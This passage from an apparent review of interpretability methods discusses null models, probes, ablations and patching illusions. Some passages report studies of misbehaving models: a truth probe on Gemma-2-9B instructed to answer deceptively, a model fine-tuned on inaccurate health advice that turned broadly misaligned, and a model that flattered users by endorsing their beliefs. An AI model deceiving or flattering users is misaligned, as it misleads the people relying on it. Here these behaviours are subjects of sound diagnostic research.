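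Trained and untrained models often scored similarly. The curves overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was wider for smaller ones. The team also ran a trained model on noise, replacing each word's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. This lowered scores to about chance, so the test can give low scores when there is no structure to describe.

Many features of the untrained models were active on a single word. One was active on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, academic papers or a vehicle's papers. Such a feature is easy to describe and gets a good score, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity over words, which is zero if all the activity falls on one word and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers,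 and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions, which suggests a concept expressed in many different words. In untrained models, entropy tended to stay lower. The trained models therefore contained something extra that the usual scores missed.

It is tempting to conclude that SAEs invent structure, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an activation **x** is a sum of a few active features, **x** = D**z**, where **z** lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

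W**x** = (WD)**z**

The same few features are active, but in new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks can preserve this kind of sparse structure and may even increase it. An SAE on a random network may therefore correctly describe structure in the text, and the mistake is to attribute that structure to the network's training.

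This might also explain why earlier studies of chess models found that SAEs did much better on trained networks than on random ones. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may be common and not match any simple pattern in the input. A random network would then pass on less for an SAE to find.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

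Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first made artificial activations from known features, building each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four SAE designs, with the total number of features and the number used at a time set to the correct values.

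The usual measure of success is *explained variance*, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs scored about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features.

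When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), despite an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK uses a fixed number of features for each activation, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have to compare SAEs against a null model instead. An SAE's *encoder* determines how active each feature is, and its *decoder* gives each feature a direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B. One had fixed random directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and one could adjust its directions only slightly from their random starting points.

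They compared these with ordinary SAEs on explained variance, auto-interpretability and two further tests. *Sparse probing* picks the one feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that feature classifies them. Guessing scores 0.5. *Causal editing* replaces feature values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

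The best restricted version came close to the ordinary SAE on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and was level on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These are the full results for BatchTopK, apart from auto-interpretability:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
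| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The close results come from different restricted versions, and none of the three matched the trained SAE on every measure. The version with fixed random directions, for example, did best of the three on sparse probing but worst on causal editing. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore helps, but less than one would expect if these scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's features.

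Random directions do well at sparse probing partly because there are so many of them. Each of these SAEs had 73,728 features, so some will match almost any concept by chance, like the 60 false alarms among 1,200 components.

The version that stays near its random start is the strongest competitor, but it is not a pure null model. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature falling within reach of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation covers only exact matches. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can stay within the limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, which is far from random. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.31 at most. Under that limit, the scores fell to 0.64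 for sparse probing and 0.68 for causal editing, so partial learning probably explains only some of the success.

In the causal editing results from other models and layers, near-ties around 0.5 mostly show that neither SAE could edit the model. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the change and 1 for leaving other facts alone, which averages to 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE and its closest competitor both scored 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.53, while one restricted SAE with an explained variance of zero scored 0.49.

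Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. If a random system gets a high score, the score can't prove that an SAE found real features, though the SAE may have found them. Restricted versions of TopK also came close to the trained one on Gemma, and the researchers infer that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. But if these metrics can't detect true features, they can't show that TopK missed them either. TopK also did best on a second artificial benchmark, in which features were correlated.

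### Metrics that reward wrong descriptions

Researchers can also test a metric by giving it a description they know is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". A common test measures what share of the pictures that activate the neuron fit the description. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal". The reverse test measures what share of the pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, and both "pet" and "dog" get a perfect score. A third test divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these, and only "pet" gets a perfect score.

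Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks, one that randomly removes half of the correct labels and one that adds false ones. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics they examined did so.

Choosing test examples badly can hide the same error. Suppose a feature is active in one sentence in 1,000, and its description fits all of those sentences but fits one sentence in 100 overall. On a test with 50 active and 50 inactive examples, the mix Korznikov and colleagues used, the description will be right more than 99% of the time. But in ordinary text, the feature would be inactive in nine out of ten sentences that the description fits.

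### Choosing the null model

A null model should lack the property in question and otherwise resemble the real system as closely as possible. Different null models therefore suit different questions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which one they chose.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
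| Random layers, trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to what the embeddings contained? |
| One block of layers random | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Is there anything special about these particular neurons or axes? |
| Early training checkpoint | Did the signal appear along with the ability? |
| Training on shuffled labels | Does the finding depend on the real link between inputs and labels? |

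The conclusion from such a test can depend on which parts of the model are randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a probe that predicted the locations of places, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers above them. The probe still explained about 38% of the variation at the last layer, not much less than it explained from the embeddings alone. If the embeddings had been random too, the trained layers would have seemed to add information that they only passed along.

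Comparing a trained network with an early checkpoint, from before it learned anything, does not isolate the effect of learning, because training also changes the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues drew some of their random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the resulting SAEs resembled those from the trained model more closely than SAEs from the true starting point did. A difference between a trained network and its early checkpoint may therefore partly reflect the scale of the weights. Later checkpoints may already have learned some of what they are supposed to lack.

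A null model can also be too easy to beat. Almost any description of real text will do better than one based on fresh noise, so beating that control alone would mean little. Simple baselines matter outside interpretability too. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" can outscore real models on some safety tests. An explanation that is supposed to reveal something new should help an observer more than the transcript alone does.

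## Experiments that remove or change an internal signal

Comparison with a null model can show that a signal depends on what a network learned, but not that the network uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use a concept that a probe can read, so researchers also have to intervene on the activations.

### Deleting a concept from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words in a text. If BERT uses parts of speech to choose a word, it should choose worse once that information is gone. Their method has five steps:

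1. Train a linear probe to read the concept from BERT's activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and continue until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and measure how much accuracy it loses.
5. Go back to the original activations, delete the same number of random directions, and compare the losses.

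To delete a direction **w** of length 1 from an activation **x**, one subtracts the part of **x** that lies along it:

**x**′ = **x** − (**w**·**x**)**w**

For example, if **x** = (2, 1) and **w** = (0.6, 0.8), then **w**·**x** = 2 and **x**′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score **w**·**x**′ is now zero, as it is for every other altered activation, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe can often find the same concept along another direction, so one round of deletion is not enough. Removing anything from the activations may do some harm, so only harm beyond that caused by the random deletions counts as evidence that BERT used the concept.

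These are the results for BERT's last layer, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the concept | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
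| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information from BERT did not lower its accuracy. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while random deletions lowered it by fewer than 5. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The result from deleting 738 dimensions is much weaker evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 and deleting that many destroys nearly everything.

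Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted more than they intended, by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two methods that delete a concept more selectively. One of them, mean projection, finds its directions from the average activation of each class and needs only one deletion per class.

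BERT does seem to use phrase boundaries when it cannot see the word it has to predict. In the experiment above, the word was visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletions. Deletions from the middle layers did the most harm, so BERT probably uses this information before the last layer. The method deletes only what a linear probe can read. After a deletion from an earlier layer, probes on later layers could often read parts of speech again, because the later layers had recovered them from what remained.

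### What a truth probe reads

*Decodability is Not Causality* examined a single probe that could distinguish true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". The paper ranked SAE features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

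Ablating 16 of the shared features changed the answer to 13% of the statements, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. But ablating the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as ablating the shared features did. Someone who watched only the probe would therefore have thought that the probe-only features mattered more to the answers.

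Deleting the probe's whole direction still changed 18% of the answers. The probe's weights alone did not reveal which features carried this effect, because they don't show how active a feature is. When the paper also took activity into account, deleting its best 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers. The study covers one layer of one model, and the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on held-out statements (12% versus 8.5%). The ablations also did not make Gemma more honest. In a set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

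If probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little effect, excluding those directions should make probes more useful for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. These probes steered much better, and their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Readable concepts that give no control

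*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the gap between reading and control during training, using eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model (AUROC of at least 0.99). The models' own answers took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the answers' AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

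Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding random directions of the same length at the same place. The effects did not clearly differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction pushed the answer the wrong way in four early combinations and helped in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. About two of 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the single success is weak evidence of a real effect. The paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal, but in most of these models they never became causal.

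This result warrants caution. A probe that works after less than 1% of training may be detecting something close to the wording of the prompt, as probes on random networks do. Xun steered at only one place in the model, and for the two largest models, measurement noise exceeded the largest effect in the study. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, a fully trained model. People tend to take more risks when a loss is still open than when it is settled. Walsh and Barkett took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled, and subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts.

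They then steered Gemma along this direction on 648 prompts that asked how much to bet and how much risk to take. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering the opposite way should have had the opposite effect. They compared the results with the unsteered model, not with steering along random directions.

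Walsh and Barkett also asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was open or settled. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of that answer only from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. These figures are rough because some of the prompts repeated the instruction by mistake. Still, if steering barely changes Gemma's answers about whether an outcome is settled, it is a poor test of whether that concept affects Gemma's bets. Gemma may use a different representation of the concept.

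Internal directions that identify a category can often also be used to change a model's output, but how well this works varies widely between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied categories, such as the country a city belongs to, in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from its internal representation and added the one for Germany. Steering succeeded if the model then rated Germany as more likely than France. For plants, animals and other organisms, the directions identified the right category 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B, and steering worked 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80% and 12%. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked in 56% of cases across all domains, compared with about 0.1% for random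 directions of the same length.

### Flags that a model learned to use

Real activations feed into later layers, unlike the unconnected neuron that Sutter and colleagues imagined, so further training can lead a model to use a signal that previously had no effect.

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each activation of Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model to use these numbers as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The flags were only supposed to indicate which topics the model's text required. The model already represented these topics in the other 3,056 numbers, so it could have set the flags correctly and otherwise ignored them.

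The model responded to the flags that Ye and Cui set. When they asked for a funny story with the animal flag forced on and the dog flag forced off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the flags for animals, dogs and programming on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often setting the flags works.

The model's other representations of the topics also faded. Before the training, probes on the whole activation identified the five topics with an average accuracy of 82%. Afterwards, probes on the 3,056 other numbers reached only 72%. For finance, a topic without a flag, accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. Ye and Cui explain the fading by saying that a second copy of the same information takes up space the model could use for something else.

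The experiment shows that a signal's causal role can change with training, so a finding that a signal is inert may no longer hold after further fine-tuning. But the training also encouraged the model to rely on the flags. In the first stage, Ye and Cui inserted the correct values themselves, which gave the model reliable information and time to learn to use it. The model had to produce the flags only in the second stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would come to depend on a flag it had only ever learned to write.

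### Choosing features by their likely effect

An SAE may have millions of features, too many to steer with one by one, so researchers first choose a shortlist. If they leave a cause off the list, they will never test it. OpenAI ran into this problem when it studied a model that it had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had begun to misbehave on other topics too.

OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after such fine-tuning and shortlisted the features whose activation had changed most. Researchers then steered with each of these features to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most do not necessarily cause the misbehaviour. For instance, fine-tuning on health advice might make a feature for medical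 vocabulary much more active, even though that feature does not make the model less honest. The method also requires two closely related models to compare.

They therefore turned to *attribution*, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular piece of text. Let **d** be the feature's direction, **x** the activation, and **x̄** the average activation over many prompts. The gradient **g** measures how the model's loss on the text changes as the activation changes, and a lower loss means that the text is more likely. Then

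attribution = −(**g**·**d**) × ((**x** − **x̄**)·**d**)

The first factor is the feature's influence on the text, and the second is how far the feature is above its average level. Suppose one feature is 10 units above average but has no influence, so **g**·**d** = 0 and its attribution is 0. Another is only 2 units above average, but **g**·**d** = −0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Ranking by activation would put the first feature above the second, and ranking by attribution would reverse the order.

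Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and subtracted one answer's attribution from the other's to isolate the misbehaviour. They then steered with the top 100 features from each method, and GPT-5 graded the results. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political commentary, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

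Influence alone would not have been a good guide either. In the study of Gemma's truth probe, ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only about 5% of the answers, perhaps because some of them were hardly active. Attribution combines influence and activity, but it only estimates the effect that steering tests directly. It assumes that a feature's effect grows linearly with its activation, and it can be badly wrong where the effect doesn't.

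### When removing a cause changes little

An ablation can also miss a real cause because other parts of the model make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts, such as which sport somebody plays. When they ablated one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some other layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

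Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and ablating it causes other layers to add back 7. The score falls by only 3 points. The layer's *direct effect* is 10 points, the amount the score would fall if every other layer stayed as it was. Its *total effect* is 3 points, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small total effect does not prove a component is unimportant.

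*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially clear case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (parts of attention layers) help it do so. Ablating all three reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations.

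Measuring one component at a time may never reveal such a backup. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and look for effects that grow. In the tiny network with nodes A and B, this would expose B as a backup for A. On GPT-2 small, the method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, researchers must already know the main components. When the team removed other sets of three heads instead, chosen because they caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, which is below chance.

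Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that these backups are dormant. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, instead of just switching them off. A dormant backup should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Most of the 81 later components they examined instead responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of them worked against the main neurons. These 52 were already doing so in the intact model, and did so less as the signal weakened.

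On this account, ablation stops a component from suppressing others rather than activating a backup. The evidence comes mostly from components associated with words for truth and falsehood, and the proportional rule holds only within the range of activations that occur naturally. But Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for names. Under either explanation, varying the strength of a component's signal, or removing it together with others, is a fairer test than a single full ablation.

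## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Ablations can miss real causes, but researchers can also mistake something for a cause when it isn't one. An edit may change a model's behaviour exactly as they predicted, but by a route that the model does not normally use. The edit's success therefore does not show how the model normally produces that behaviour.

### A patch worked by hand

If researchers think that a concept occupies a single direction, they can use *subspace patching*, which copies only the part of a component's activation that lies along it. Let **x** be the activation in the run that receives the patch, **s** the activation in the source run, and **v** a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

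**x**′ = **x** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**x**)**v**

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃, and the two are always equal. Patching h₃ from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should.

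Now we patch along **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which leaves h₃ alone:

1. The input 1 gives **x** = (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives **s** = (5, 0, 5).
2. **v**·**x** is 1/√2 and **v**·**s** is 5/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by **v** gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to **x** gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This direction looks as good as h₃ if you check only the output. But h₁ is *disconnected*, meaning it holds the input but doesn't affect the output. h₂ is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Copying h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Copying h₂ alone changes nothing. Only copying along the combined direction turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described work similarly, except that they involve an output direction the model normally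 uses.

### Two cases in real models

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model must choose between two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this information to copy the other name. The information travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. An MLP layer, which processes each token separately, sits between the two groups of heads. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

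The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a linear alignment map, to find a direction in the layer's 3,072 hidden values. Patching along this direction was supposed to make the model behave as if the names were swapped. The layer compresses its hidden values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. For comparison, the team also searched for a direction in the residual stream.

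| Patched part | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a negative figure means that its preference for the right name grew. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared without the part of the direction that can't reach the output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. (Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from all later layers, so for that test the team removed the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore.)

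As a null model, they also trained a direction on an MLP layer with random weights and added the effect of patching it to GPT-2's real activations. This had an even stronger effect than patching the direction in the trained layer. Whether such a patch succeeds therefore seems to depend more on where the layer sits in the network than on anything the layer has learned.

In the second case, from the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall and trained directions to make the model complete, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches switched the answers only when they included their disconnected parts. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

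This helps to explain a puzzle about *fact editing*, which changes a model's weights permanently. A method called ROME replaces the output matrix W of one MLP layer with W + **pq**ᵀ, which adds (**q**·**x**)**p** to the layer's output for any activation **x**. This is called a *rank-one* edit because the added vector is always a multiple of **p**. A patch along **v** likewise adds a multiple of one fixed vector, W**v**. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every such patch, some rank-one edit has the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. They also closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing activations along one direction, but the imitation failed without that direction's disconnected part.

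Editing a layer can change a model's answer about a fact even if that layer never stored the fact. This is fine if the goal is only to change the answer, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that a real representation can lie partly along disconnected directions, because activations vary along those too. In the tiny network, the output stays the same whenever 2h₂ + h₃ does, so the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks like an illusion by the original paper's test even though it is the correct direction.

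The figure is 1.8 because (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5. The connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled, and it gives 2.6 without rescaling. Either way, the test fails to distinguish the good direction from the bad one. The tiny network is an unusually poor place to use this test because it has only one output, whereas a real MLP layer has hundreds. With one output, every direction has the same connected part apart from its length.

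Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. They regard a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that the preference for the right name could fall by half while its probability moved only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example starts from a near-tie, whereas GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% on the logarithmic scale that Makelov and colleagues used would leave about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this fall is large for one component, because several components normally share such a signal.

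Their objection to the second case is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may not work on other pairs. The case is still evidence that a careless search can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that a careful one can.

The two sides agree on much. Both found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any trace of it in the MLP layer, and both expect directions like the one in that layer to be common. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. The two sides still disagree about how to describe such a direction. The MLP layer may contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, in which case the patch has revealed something real about the network. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, since the effect also appears with random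 weights and the explanation would have to apply to almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

They admit that whether the direction is "illusory" depends on which parts of a model count as natural units. If we rotate the tiny network's hidden values, that direction takes over the role of h₃. But in a real model, such a rotation would mix attention heads with MLP layers, which seem to have different functions.

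In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often ordinary interventions succeed through hidden pathways. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) came mainly through those pathways. A method that searches for whatever changes the output will apparently use a hidden pathway if there is one.

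The unmodified models seemed to have few such routes. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test on subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss routes in which each neuron stays within its range but the combination is abnormal.

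### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often edit a model to confirm that they have found where it stores something. They commonly use *causal tracing* to make the first guess at the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name cuts this probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. The layers whose activations restore most of the probability supposedly store the fact.

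Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better when the fact traces to the layer being edited. The correlation between tracing and success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

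These numbers call for caution because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

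Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have contributed. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, since it may correctly show which activations carry a fact without showing where an edit works best.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. In LLaDA, edits worked better at layers with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of 0.98), but this relationship was much weaker in Dream (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and words with stronger tracing effects. Both studies compare one layer with another, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact, so the results can all be true. Tracing can also give different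 results when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a problem with using edits to confirm localization. They used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the model Alpaca-7B, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at these heads made the model more truthful, but adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. With the random heads as a control, the result looks clear.

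The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits at the probe's heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model to be truthful, but edits at random heads often did too. When the researchers edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The first comparison had shown only that the simple edit suited the heads that the probe chose, perhaps because both the edit and the probe came from the same activations.

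### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even when an intervention works through the expected route, it may not work on every input. Suppose a researcher steers a model on 100 prompts. On 70 of them, the probability of the desired answer rises by 20 percentage points, and on the other 30 it falls by 20. The mean change is

(70 × 20 − 30 × 20) / 100 = +8 points

No prompt changed by 8 points and almost a third got worse, so a report of "+8" wrongly suggests a modest improvement. If stronger steering doubled the effects, the mean would rise to 16 and look even more convincing, while the 30 prompts that got worse would each do so by 40 points. If 50 prompts improved and 50 got worse, the mean would be zero and the direction would seem to have no effect, even though it had a large effect on every prompt.

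*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real examples. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for a task with two names, but it was involved only when the names came in one order. In the second, researchers steered a model on questions about gun rights. The average effect increased steadily with steering strength, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the wrong way.

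Reporting the spread as well as the mean helps. In the example with 70 and 30 prompts, the standard deviation is about 18 points, more than twice the mean. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is even easier to interpret. Researchers can also compare groups, such as the two orders of names, but they should choose the groups in advance to avoid chance findings.

### Controls for interventions

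Several controls can expose an edit that works for the wrong reason, though each has a weakness.

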